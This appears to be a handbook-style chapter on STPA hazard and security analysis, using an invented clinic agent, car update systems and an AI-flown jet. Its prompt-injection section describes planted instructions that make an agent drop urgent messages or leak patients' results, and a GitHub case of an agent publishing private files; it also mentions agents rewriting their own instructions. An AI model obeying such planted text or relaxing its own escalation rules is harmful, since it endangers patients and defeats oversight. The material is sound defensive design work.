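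A typical procedure in the car industry is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which has several versions. Analysts identify threats with STRIDE in one version, HEAVENS, and with attack trees in another, EVITA. An attack tree resembles a fault tree but has an attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it below. Analysts then rate the threats. One scheme that Lee and Madnick describe takes into account whether attackers have the skill, time and money for an attack, how motivated they are, and how much damage they would do.

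STPA-Sec has no rating step. Yu et al. consider this a limitation because designers have limited resources and need to know which causes to tackle first. They suggest borrowing EVITA's ratings. Analysts can also use TARA and STPA in sequence. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, lists them among 15 separate methods and advises carrying relevant risks from an earlier TARA into later analyses.

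Threat modelling for AI systems can also use ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. It records what attackers try to achieve (tactics) and how they do it (techniques). The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests using it because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat security as a box-ticking exercise. EC-Council, which trains security professionals, counts 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 countermeasures in ATLAS. These figures will soon be out of date, since MITRE (2026) now updates the catalogue every month. MITRE has also added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. In an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to identify "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers rely on. Blocking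 one should disrupt more than one attack.

### What a loss-first analysis can miss

An analyst who starts from losses may miss a technical route that any experienced attacker would know. Torkildson and colleagues analyzed their boat, a three-metre model of a concept ship, with STPA and STPA-Sec, then found several such omissions by trying five threat modelling methods. A data-flow diagram, which shows where data enters, moves and is stored, revealed five more threats. Misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse a function, revealed two. An attack tree and a business process diagram revealed one each, and a language for modelling social relationships revealed none.

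Most of the five threats from the data-flow diagram involved missing encryption. STPA-Sec had missed them because an eavesdropper does not affect how the boat steers. The process diagram showed that a malicious operator could record keystrokes and learn what the boat was carrying. In *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) had already found limitations in STPA-Sec when they applied it to a hybrid vehicle's battery management system. According to Yu et al., these included little guidance on deliberate causes and no coverage of data exchanges outside the control loop.

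The boat study is modest evidence. The same researchers did every analysis, so they might also have found more threats by taking a second look with STPA-Sec alone. They recommend doing the security analysis before the safety analysis because they found more communications that needed encryption in that order. But by then they knew the boat better and had drawn a fuller diagram that included a 4G link, so the order may not explain the improvement.

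STPA-Sec can sometimes identify eavesdropping. Yu et al. write that it cannot address such issues directly, but their own STPA-Sec analysis of a phone that unlocks a car includes a case where the phone registers successfully while its password leaks, with eavesdropping as one of the causes. They had listed the leak of sensitive information as a system-level vulnerability at the start. Torkildson and colleagues had also listed loss of information but still missed the encryption, so including the right loss seems to be necessary but not enough.

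The reply to the objection is that Young and Leveson meant STPA-Sec to add to existing security methods, in a team that includes security experts. Those experts can use known attacks in step 4. Catalogues also have gaps. A nurse's mistake in taking an empty urgent list to mean that no patient needs help fits none of STRIDE's categories, and no catalogue contains an attack that nobody has yet described. The reply is fair, but it implies that STPA-Sec shouldn't be the only security analysis.

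### Ways of joining the two

*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines safety and security analysis in one procedure for systems such as power grids. It adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. In the clinic's diagram, for example, the single arrow from the agent to the urgent list might represent a web server, a database and the password that the agent uses to sign in. Once these components are named, a security expert can say much more about how someone might attack them.

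In STPA-DFSec, a version of STPA, Yu et al. replace the control structure with a data-flow diagram. Its boxes are functions that process data, such as "encrypt" or "transmit", and its arrows are the data that pass between them. For each function, the analyst considers three cases: it does not run, it runs, or it runs but takes too long. The analyst then looks for causes in the function's algorithm, its inputs, how other software calls it, the computing resources it needs, and its communication links.

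In the phone and car example, the data-flow analysis splits a broad STPA-Sec scenario, that someone had maliciously modified the phone's software, into three more useful ones: the phone skips encryption but reports success, encrypts with a forged key, or uses an altered algorithm. Tracing a function to the commands that use it also shows that a single weakness can affect registering, logging in and locking the door. Programmers can therefore use the data-flow version to find where a weakness might be and the original to see what it could do to the service. Yu et al. recommend the data-flow version as a complement to the original. It requires knowledge of how the system processes data, which may not exist early in a project. It probably suits the clinic's website and database better than its agent, because an encryption function has a definite correct output and a reply to a patient does not.

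The simplest way to combine the two is to leave STPA unchanged and use a threat catalogue in step 4. For each UCA, the analyst goes around the control loop and checks which techniques in the catalogue could cause it. If a technique could do harm but matches no UCA, the analyst returns to an earlier step, as with the impostor who asks for test results. Yu et al. treat known attacks in this way, as secondary clues that are useful but not essential. A team that started with 170 techniques instead might run out of time before it considered what the clinic most needs to prevent. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* goes beyond a catalogue by combining a modified STPA with a model of the adversary.

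### An update channel as the target

The same team had earlier tried the data-flow approach on a car's system for diagnostics and software updates. Manufacturers rely on this system to repair faulty software. Attackers could also use it to install malicious software or steal private data (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020, *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis*).

Their analysis starts with four hazards: the system leaks sensitive information, uses maliciously modified data without detecting it, fails to complete its task, or works with an unauthenticated device. The vehicle's interface checks an incoming update, which then travels over the internal network to the device that needs it. That device checks the update again. The researchers identified 17 insecure behaviours and 23 loss scenarios for the functions along this route. In one scenario, an attacker bypasses the check and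 the system reports that the data passed. This scenario leads to two constraints: nothing may bypass the check, and if something does, the system must detect this and abort.

The researchers then analysed an update at a manufacturer's site, where the attacker might be an insider with time and some knowledge of the system. Modified data could get past the vehicle's interface because the interface does not check for changes, because its check is too weak to catch a good forgery, or because the attacker has replaced the interface with a fake. A stronger check in the real interface would not stop an attack that uses a fake one, so the researchers added constraints requiring the car to protect the interface from replacement and to refuse service if it detects a fake.

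Yu and colleagues compared their 23 loss scenarios with EVITA's attack tree for a similar update, which contains ten attack methods. All ten matched at least one scenario, but some scenarios, including the bypassed check, had no counterpart in the tree. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers did the matching themselves and their scenarios are broad enough to make a match easy. "Someone modifies data in transit", for example, covers many attacks.

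They also assumed that the system works properly unless someone interferes with it, which excludes mistakes in development. Their analysis therefore covers false updates but not genuine ones that do harm, such as a faulty update from the manufacturer, which would pass every check.

Lee and Madnick examine updates at the level of a whole fleet of self-driving vehicles for shared rides. Their control structure includes the fleet's operator, its control centre and the software supplier, and they find 15 UCAs. The control centre may install an unauthorised update. It may also fail to install a genuine update, or install it too late, when the vehicles have a known weakness. An analyst who thinks only about intruders could easily overlook the failure to install a genuine update.

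### The clinic's agent under attack

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it may treat part of that material as an instruction. Security engineers call deliberately exploiting this weakness prompt injection. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

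An attacker might send the clinic a message with planted instructions that make the agent take other patients' messages off the urgent list. The attack is new, but the grid already lists its effect as UCA-11. If the agent instead stops escalating urgent messages, the effect is UCA-8. If it sends the attacker another patient's test results, the effect is UCA-14.

UCA-11 can also happen by accident, so the analyst writes two scenarios for it:

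- Scenario 3: A patient writes about chest pain and an hour later sends a second message asking for an appointment. The agent treats the two as duplicates and removes the first from the urgent list.
- Scenario 4: An attacker plants instructions in a message, and the agent removes other patients' messages from the urgent list.

One constraint answers both:

- C-5: The software that runs the urgent list must refuse to remove a message until a nurse has opened it [Scenarios 3 and 4].

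C-5 works against both accident and attack because the list's software enforces it regardless of why the agent gave the command. The clinic shouldn't rely on the prompt to enforce it, because planted instructions might override the prompt. C-3, under which the nurse receives the messages that the agent answered without escalating, also guards against both, provided that separate software sends them. C-2, the question about blood thinners, is less robust because, if it exists only in the prompt, it may prevent an accident but fail under attack.

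Another constraint is useful only against the attacker:

- C-6: When the clinic finds planted instructions in a message, it must block the sender's account and review everything the agent did after reading the message [Scenario 4].

The patient with chest pain has done nothing wrong, and blocking that account would make matters worse. An attacker whose first message fails can send another. Doshi and colleagues note that detectors only make catching an attack more likely, and that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. C-6 can therefore limit the damage, but it can't replace C-5. C-5 is also harder to enforce against an attacker, because it depends on the mark showing that a nurse has opened a message. Nobody in Scenario 3 has a reason to forge that mark, but an attacker does, so the software should accept it only from a signed-in nurse.

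The clinic could also take away the agent's ability to remove messages. That would eliminate UCA-11 whatever its cause, but the nurses would have to clear the duplicates themselves. A team that started its analysis from prompt injection might have bought a better detector without considering whether the agent needed to remove messages.

### When safety and security constraints conflict

C-6 creates a hazard of its own. The blocked account may belong to a real patient whose password someone has stolen and who may need care the same day [H-1]. Torkildson and colleagues use a classification in which safety and security requirements can depend on each other, reinforce each other, conflict, or have no connection. C-5 serves both safety and security, but under C-6 they conflict. Here the clinic can change the design so that messages from a blocked account go straight to a nurse instead of the agent.

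The conflict is harder to resolve for cars. Yu and colleagues require the car to abort an update if it detects modified data, while Lee and Madnick list a missing update as unsafe when the vehicle has a known weakness. Both are reasonable, but an attacker who can't install a false update might still corrupt every genuine one, so that the car keeps aborting and running its old software. Both data-flow studies also include cases where checking or encrypting data takes so long that the system fails to do its job.

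Doshi and colleagues point out that people who receive too many approval requests get used to them and stop paying attention, so asking a person to approve each action may do less for safety and security than it seems to. They propose sorting actions into four groups: those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those that need a person's approval. This is meant to limit requests to decisions that could lead to a loss. At the clinic, the software might let the agent confirm an appointment without asking, but require a nurse's approval before it sends test results to an account that a relative also reads.

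*Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) warns that keeping safety and security from harming each other may take a large and rigorous effort. STPA-Sec can make some conflicts easier to find, because both kinds of constraint trace back to the same list of losses, and a context table can flag them. But STPA-Sec has no rule for weighing one loss against another. If a patient urgently needs a test result while the nurse is busy, and a relative can read the patient's account, the clinic has to decide whether it is worse to delay the result or to risk disclosing it to the relative.

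## How the analysis is repeated after a change or update

The clinic's analysis describes the service as it was when the analyst finished. Leveson and Thomas treat planned and unplanned changes separately. A planned change, such as a new tool, always needs a hazard analysis. With an unplanned change, such as when a nurse gradually stops checking the agent's replies, someone first has to notice it. Most companies have rules for evaluating planned changes, but staff often skip them. One reason is that redoing the analysis may be too expensive to be practical if nobody recorded how hazards, scenarios and design features are connected.

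### The steps, and what they reopen

With those links on record, the analyst can redo only the parts that a change has made unreliable. Finding those parts is called change-impact analysis. One way to carry it through to release has six steps:

1. Describe the change as an edit to the control structure.
2. Follow the traceability links from each edited element.
3. Reopen the scenarios that the change affects.
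4. Look for new interactions.
5. Derive the safety constraints again.
6. Turn the constraints into tests and run them before release.

Step 1 matters because an analyst can't tell from a release note such as "upgraded the assistant" which controller, command, feedback or process has changed. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent's policies and stored knowledge can change, as well as its prompt and tools. In STPA terms, a new prompt may change the agent's responsibilities or its decision rule, while new stored knowledge changes its process model.

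The clinic's labels link a constraint up to a loss, but Step 2 also needs links from each scenario to the parts of the system it depends on. Scenario 1, the patient with the headache, depends on the nightly refresh, the prompt and the way the model reads messages. Unless the analyst lists these elements beside each scenario, someone will have to reread every scenario after every change.

In step 3, the analyst reopens a scenario if at least one of these is true:

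- it depends on an element that the change has altered;
- the analyst dismissed it earlier because of an assumption that no longer holds;
- it runs through a link that did not exist before.

The second condition works only if the analyst kept the dismissed scenarios and the reasons for dismissing them. Estimates of likelihood are also assumptions. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. The assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

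A control structure is made of loops, so an analyst who followed its arrows and reopened everything downstream of a change, to be safe, would soon reach nearly every element. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) does something similar for AI agents at banks, but it works there because the graph has almost no loops. In the paper's simulation of 17 agents, one failed validation blocked the six agents that depended on the failed one and left the other ten running.

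### First update: a tool for renewing prescriptions

Suppose the clinic lets its agent renew prescriptions. The edit adds a control action, a process for it to control (the pharmacy's supply of medicines) and a confirmation from the pharmacy. It also adds a less obvious link: the tool writes each renewal into the patient's record, which the agent later reads in the summary. The grid grows from 12 cells to 16, and each new cell contains a UCA:

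- UCA-15 (not given): The agent does not renew a prescription when the patient is about to run out of a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly [H-1].
- UCA-16 (given): The agent renews a prescription when the patient has started another medicine that reacts with it [H-4].
- UCA-17 (too early): The agent renews a prescription before the clinic has the blood test result that determines the dose [H-4].
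- UCA-18 (lasts too long): The agent leaves automatic monthly renewals running after a doctor has stopped the medicine [H-4].

The old list of hazards covered wrong advice but not wrong medicines, because the service could not supply medicines. The analyst therefore has to go back to step 1 of STPA and add H-4, "the service supplies a patient with a medicine, or an amount of it, that is unsafe for that patient [L-1]". Leveson and Thomas note that hazards rarely change, but changes to a system can introduce new ones.

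Scenario 1 reopens because it depends on the record summary, which the tool has altered. The nightly delay could previously lead to bad advice. Now a hospital doctor might prescribe a new medicine in the morning, and that afternoon the agent might renew an old one that reacts with it. C-1, which requires the summary to show when the software last refreshed it, is too weak for this, so the analyst adds a constraint:

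- C-7: The renewal tool must check the current record, not the nightly summary, before it issues a medicine [Scenario 1].

The analyst also reconsiders a scenario dismissed earlier. When a patient's connection drops, the website may send the message twice, and the agent may act on it twice. This had seemed harmless because a second reply only repeats the first and the calendar rejects double bookings. But a second renewal gives the patient twice the intended supply.

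- Scenario 5: The website resends a request after a lost connection, and the agent renews the same prescription twice.
- C-8: The renewal tool must refuse a second renewal of the same medicine within TBD days [Scenario 5].

The new link through the record creates another scenario. Each renewal updates the date the clinic last prescribed the medicine. A month later, the agent takes the recent date as a sign that a doctor has reviewed the treatment, so it renews the prescription again.

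- Scenario 6: The agent treats its own earlier renewals as evidence of a doctor's approval, and the patient goes a year without a review.
- C-9: The renewal tool must refuse to renew a medicine that no doctor has reviewed for TBD months [Scenario 6].

No old link leads to Scenario 6, so looking for new interactions is a separate step. Useful things to look for are loops that the change has closed and processes that now have two controllers. For example, doctors and the agent can both renew prescriptions, so each may assume that the other has done it. Parts with no safety role need checking too. *Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates* mentions an infotainment update that made a car's head-up display flash bright purple. Analysts also need to review the threat model, because the agent is now a target for people who want drugs.

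### Second update: a replacement model

Some months later, the supplier replaces the language model. The agent still has the same four commands and receives the same feedback, so the diagram doesn't change and the grid stays at 16 cells. But the analysts have to reopen every scenario that depends on how the agent interprets messages.

That is a large share of the analysis. The agent now has 17 UCAs, including UCA-14 from the threat modelling, and applying the four templates in Thomas's revised scenario step to them gives 68 broad scenarios. In 17 of these, the agent has the right information but makes the wrong decision, and all 17 depend on the model. Several detailed scenarios also depend on it, including Scenario 3, in which the agent mistakes a second message for a duplicate, and Scenario 4, in which it obeys planted instructions. The new model may be more or less likely to make each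 of these errors.

The analyst must also check how the clinic enforces each constraint. Ordinary software enforces C-5, C-7, C-8 and C-9, so they still hold. But C-2, the question about blood thinners, exists only in the prompt, and nobody knows yet whether the new model will follow it as reliably as the old one did.

A new model is easier to overlook than a new tool, because a developer has to connect a tool and someone has to fill in its four empty cells, while a new model leaves no gap in the documents. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a provider can change a model without its customers changing anything, so there may be no event at the clinic to prompt a new analysis. They propose software that regularly checks the provider's model version and compares each agent's tools and prompt with the registered ones. This would detect an unannounced model change only if the provider changes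 the version label.

A replacement model may be better on average and still make some unsafe control actions more common. Suppose the new model misses fewer urgent messages because it escalates more messages of every kind. UCA-8 becomes rarer, but UCA-9, in which routine messages delay urgent ones, becomes more common. Patients with urgent symptoms could then wait longer even if the model's overall accuracy score rose.

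### Turning constraints into tests

A constraint already contains most of what a test needs. *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (2018) proposes verifying STPA's safety requirements through behaviour-driven development, in which developers write each test as a short "given, when, then" statement. A test for C-2 might be "given a patient whose record lists no blood thinner, when the patient reports a knock on the head, then the agent asks about blood thinners before it gives advice."

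A few runs may be enough for C-8, because the same software gives the same answer each time, but an agent may answer the same message differently each time, so one pass is weak evidence that it will pass again. If the agent passes all 300 of 300 independent trials, the clinic can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such messages, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This applies only to messages like those in the test.

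The clinic can also run the old and new models on the same messages. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this comparison for systems that keep changing, with dated evidence that can be traced to earlier versions. The comparison helps find what has become worse. But if the old model often failed to ask about blood thinners, a new one that fails to ask equally often is no safer.

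### Changes that nobody announces

Many changes happen without a software release. For example, patients may start sending photographs, parents may start writing about their children, and nurses may come to trust the agent more than they should. Leveson suggests using leading indicators to detect such changes. These are signs, monitored during operation, that an assumption behind the safety analysis no longer holds. Companies, especially in the petrochemical industry, have long looked for general indicators that would work anywhere, such as a maintenance backlog. Leveson thinks decades of this effort have brought little progress, and proposes deriving indicators from the assumptions behind each system instead.

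Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers required it to work with up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. They assumed that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would not become denser for the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations rely on this figure, so someone has to monitor traffic density and recheck those calculations if it exceeds the figure.

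Other assumptions concern people. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after air traffic control and the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, gave conflicting instructions. TCAS's designers had assumed that pilots would follow TCAS in such a conflict and that airlines would train them to do so, but one of the airlines had not given this training for a long time. Two air traffic controllers were also supposed to be on duty, but the control centre had been breaking this rule at night for a while. Checking either the training or the staffing could have given a warning before the collision.

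Leveson and Thomas recommend recording four things for each indicator: the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it is false. The clinic's list might begin like this:

| Assumption | How to check it | When | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' messages resemble the test messages | Measure the share that contain photographs or are in a new language | Weekly | Send the unfamiliar kinds to a nurse, and write new tests |
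| Only adults use the service | Look for messages about children in a random sample | Monthly | Send such messages to a nurse, and reopen the scenarios about doses |
| The nurse reads the replies that C-3 provides | Add a few replies with known errors, and count how many the nurse catches | Monthly | Reduce the number of replies, or add staff |

The third row covers growing reliance on the system. In *Safety-III*, a 2026 paper on healthcare, Leveson argues that people who see no losses for a while start to believe the risk has fallen, although only their perception has changed. Overconfidence can then alter their behaviour and increase the risk. For example, a nurse who has read 5,000 good replies has a reason to skim the next one, and no software log will record this as a change in behaviour.

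Designers can protect an assumption as well as monitor it. In Leveson's terms, a shaping action helps keep the assumption true, as when the website refuses to open accounts for children. A hedging action prepares for its failure, for example by sending any message about a child to a nurse. A signpost is an event that triggers a check, so nobody has to check everything all the time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists events that could serve as signposts for AI systems, including model updates, sudden gains in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

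Detecting a problem helps only if someone acts on it. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, an audit had reported many of the defects that led to it, but the company never made sure they were corrected. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept its tanks cool, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the alarm would no longer warn that the tanks had warmed past the old limit. Leveson adds that people tend to discount warnings that are stressful or that conflict with their other goals. The handbook therefore advises writing the response before the indicator is needed, and perhaps having someone outside the project do the checking.

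The approach's weakness is that it covers only assumptions that somebody wrote down. Also, we know which warnings mattered at Bhopal and Überlingen because we know the outcome. Leveson acknowledges that warning signs may be recognisable only in hindsight. A clinic with 50 indicators would probably see several false alarms for each real one.

### Systems that change themselves

Some systems change their own behaviour while running, so no new release prompts a repeat of the analysis. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to cover these systems. It separates the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which adjusts it. The managing system monitors conditions, analyses them, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. In the diagram, each of these functions is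 a controller that can give unsafe commands, and the shared knowledge is their process model.

The analyst then classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety. The clinic examples here are invented:

| Type | What the system may change | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that affects a safety function | The website changes its colours at night |
| I | It chooses from a fixed set of options that are safe in all conditions | Software chooses between two approved ways of sorting the urgent list |
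| II | It chooses from a fixed set of options that are safe only in certain conditions | Software lets the agent escalate more messages while a second nurse is on duty |
| III | It uses options that nobody could define or show to be safe beforehand | The agent rewrites its own instructions after reading complaints |

The type determines what the analyst must consider. Even for Type 0, monitoring might interfere with the work, for instance by using too much processor time. For Type I, the system might apply an option that is not in the approved set. For Type II, the system's information about conditions may be late or wrong, as when the second nurse has gone home but the rota still shows two. Type III adds the possibility that the system switches to a safe fallback too late or has conflicting goals.

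Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems. They found 8 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 12 loss scenarios for a water heater of their own design, 29 UCAs and 33 scenarios for a wireless sensor network, and 45 UCAs and 60 scenarios for an underwater vehicle. In one scenario, radio interference weakens the sensor network and its goals conflict. The planner cannot find a configuration that satisfies all of them, so it changes nothing, and security staff never hear about an incident.

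These results show that the method is usable. Diemert and Weber leave open whether other analysts would get the same results and whether the extension finds more than ordinary STPA does. For Type III, the analysis is also limited to the mechanism that makes the changes, because the changes themselves don't exist yet.

Agents built on language models can combine several types. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms in an Amazon warehouse. It mostly uses tools that another agent wrote and validated before deployment, and writes new code only when it needs to. Choosing a validated tool is close to Type I, although passing tests on labelled cases doesn't make a tool safe in all conditions. Writing new code is Type III. On 1,500 past alarms, the ready-made tools cut errors by up to 53%, so having the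 agent improvise less also made it more accurate.

An agent that rewrites its own software can also make an ordinary maintenance mistake. *SEAGym* (2026), which presents a test environment for such agents, reports an update that added a setting to one file when the code receiving it could not yet accept it. All ten tasks in the next batch failed before they started. It would be harder to notice if an agent relaxed its own rule for escalating messages, because everything would keep running.

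### When suppliers hold part of the analysis

The links between scenarios and components may also stop at a company's boundary. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023), Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed 14 safety experts in the car industry. Twelve said carmakers and suppliers don't have full technical transparency, and 12 said a subsystem supplier doesn't receive the definition of the whole vehicle function. Such a supplier can't identify the vehicle's hazards, so it can't do the first step of STPA. When it changes a part, neither company can trace the effect from the part to a loss.

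The proposed method, Sub-STPA, lets a supplier start from the safety requirements passed down by the carmaker instead of from losses and hazards. The supplier models only its own subsystem and links its results to those requirements. In the example, a camera system that detects objects, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. After seeing Sub-STPA and the existing method without being told which was new, 11 of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for such a supplier. Their recommendation is an opinion about a hypothetical example, and the study didn't trace a real change through the links.

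The clinic's equivalent would be a requirement such as "the model must follow an instruction to ask about medicines", which the model's supplier could test before each release. The supplier could do this without knowing about blood thinners or nightly refreshes, and without showing the clinic the weights. But Scenario 1 arises from the combination of the model and the refresh, so only the clinic can find scenarios of that kind. A small clinic may also be unable to make a large AI company accept its requirements.

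### Can frequent releases afford this?

A full STPA analysis may be reasonable the first time, but it takes too much work to repeat for every release. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defends the effort STPA requires by citing a pilot at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work. *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022) reports that carmakers usually release software every three months during development and every six months once production has started. A clinic could change its prompt several times a day.

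One reply is that the analyst repeats only the reopened part. The same paper argues that a control structure shows which commands a change affects more clearly than a written description does. Paul Albertella of the software company Codethink describes storing STPA results as structured files alongside the source code, so that scripts can reject a UCA with no hazard, report constraints with no test, and trigger an impact analysis when someone adds or changes a control action. *An Exploratory Study of Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) builds STPA into each sprint, the short period of work after which a team reviews its product, so that the analysis grows with the design.

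This works better for the renewal tool than for the replacement model, because a trigger based on changed control actions would flag the tool but not the model. Even a perfect trigger would leave at least 17 broad scenarios to review. A saving in effort is plausible, but its size is unknown. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* says only that the approach could reduce the effort of updating the analysis, and recommends a pilot study to measure costs and benefits.

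Engineers can also analyse a range of changes in advance. Guissouma and colleagues give each software module a contract that states what the module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Engineers then check the difference between the old and new versions instead of the whole vehicle. The researchers demonstrated this with three updates to a driver assistance system on a prototype. The clinic could let staff change the agent's tone, greeting and opening hours without a new analysis, but require one for changes to its escalation rules. This approach suits ordinary software best. Changing the tone of a prompt might also change how a model judges urgency, so the clinic should still run its tests.

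A staged rollout limits the harm from whatever the analysis missed. The clinic might use the new model for 5% of messages at first and return to the old one if problems appear. But a small trial can easily miss rare problems. If the agent handles 300 messages a day, the new model will receive 15 of them. If one message in 2,000 comes from a patient who takes blood thinners and has hit their head, the new model will receive such a message about once every four months.

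Rollback restores the old software, but it can't recall a medicine that a patient has already taken. It also changes the control structure. If the clinic removes the renewal tool after a fault, the automatic renewals that the agent set up may continue at the pharmacy, and the agent can no longer stop them. This is UCA-18 with a new cause, so the clinic needs to analyse the rollback before it releases the tool.

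## Case studies of AI-enabled systems

The clinic example illustrates STPA, but because it is invented, it can't show whether the method works in practice. Analysts have also applied STPA to real and planned systems with learned components, including a military jet, an alarm for infections in newborns and a facial recognition system.

The case studies below can show that analysts found hazards, and sometimes that engineers changed something as a result, but not how many hazards the analysts missed, because nobody has a complete list to check against. Two teams analyzing the same system independently could provide a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so its 25 are perhaps half of a total of about 50. Together the teams have found 35, which leaves about 15 unfound. The true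 number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards. In each case study below, only one team did the analysis.

### An aircraft flown by a neural network

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. In this method, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agents received data on the aircraft's state, its safety limits and other objects around it, and set the throttle, the roll rate and the load factor, which is how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down. The agents had trained in simulation, and a separate programme had developed the aircraft.

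Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe the analysis that preceded the flight. Ryan Bowers is an engineer at the 40th Flight Test Squadron. The test team already had three layers of protection:

- On the aircraft, command limiters cut back any command outside a minimum and maximum, and an automatic mechanism disabled the agent if the aircraft went beyond its speed or altitude limits.
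- The agents had learned in training to stay within the limits, and would disable themselves if they exceeded them.
- Under the test procedures, the remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if the aircraft passed certain limits.

The analysts held three sessions. The first lasted four days and covered only the aircraft. The second lasted five days and added the AI. Both included training in STPA. The third lasted two days and examined the AI in more detail. Throughout, the analysts treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the protections around it would be sufficient. Much of their control structure therefore consisted of people: a test conductor, the remote pilot, an operator who loaded the agent's tasks, and a pilot watching from a crewed aircraft nearby.

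Their first finding was that the command limiters checked each command separately, so they would not stop a dangerous combination of commands that were each within limits. The limiters also took no account of earlier commands, so an agent could have rocked the aircraft back and forth more and more violently without any command going out of range. The limiters would still have worked as designed, much like the computer in the English reactor. Bowers and Thomas recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres.

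The second finding was that testers couldn't easily change the speed and altitude limits at which the aircraft disabled the agent. With the limits fixed, they could test the shutoff only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. If the limits had been adjustable, testers could have set an artificial floor well above the real one and flown through it to check that the agent switched off. The recommendation was to make such limits adjustable and to involve testers earlier in the design.

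The third finding concerned feedback to the remote pilot, who could see whether "autonomy mode" was on but could not directly see what the agent was doing. The mode could be on when the agent was not in control, so the pilot might draw a reasonable but false conclusion from a correct display. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication of the agent's status. According to their paper's abstract, which appears in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion over who was flying could have been catastrophic.

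A fourth finding, from the abstract, is that the scripted manoeuvre used to hand control back to the pilot safely created new risks. In this manoeuvre, the aircraft levelled out and steadied its speed. An automatic safeguard also gives commands, so it belongs in the control structure with the agent.

This is the most persuasive of the case studies because the analysts began after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments had finished, so any problems they found had remained after those assessments. But several days of fresh attention from the test team might have revealed some of the same gaps with another method, and Thomas, who helped report the success, had also helped write the handbook. Bowers and Thomas report that the design was already fixed when the analysis started, so the team had to address some problems through extra test procedures, which tend to be heavy-handed. They recommend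 using STPA during design and setting aside at least five days for a detailed analysis with the test team and operators present.

An earlier paper, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), also applied STPA to a neural network with safeguards around it. It defines UCAs to include unsafe feedback as well as unsafe commands, so the misleading "autonomy mode" display would belong in step 3 of the analysis instead of step 4.

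### Can analysts use STPA on a model they can't read?

In step 4 of STPA, an analyst often explains an unsafe control action by a flaw in the controller's process model. If nobody can read a neural network's process model, there seems to be nothing to analyse. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that STPA assumes analysts can examine individual control actions and their contexts, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's logic is spread across a whole network.

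The analysts in the XQ-58A study didn't need to know why an agent might send a dangerous pair of commands, only that the limiters would let the pair through. Their findings would also still apply after an update, since the limiters and the pilot's display would be the same for a retrained agent.

This approach can miss useful fixes, though, as a teaching example from the same presentation by Bowers and Thomas shows. An uncrewed aircraft aborts its landing when it is low on fuel. Its software has measured a sideways slip at altitude, inferred that the crosswind at the landing site is too strong, and followed a rule to abort immediately. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so the operator expects the aircraft to land and doesn't order it to. Knowing this, analysts can suggest giving the software a wind measurement from the ground. If they assumed only that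 the software might abort at any time, they would still see that the operator needs a way to force a landing, but they would have no particular reason to think of the wind measurement.

Treating the model as a black box therefore helps analysts limit the effects of unsafe commands more than it helps them reduce their frequency. It works best where something simple can override the model. A remote pilot can take over a test aircraft, but if the clinic assumed its agent might write anything at any time, a nurse would have to approve every reply.

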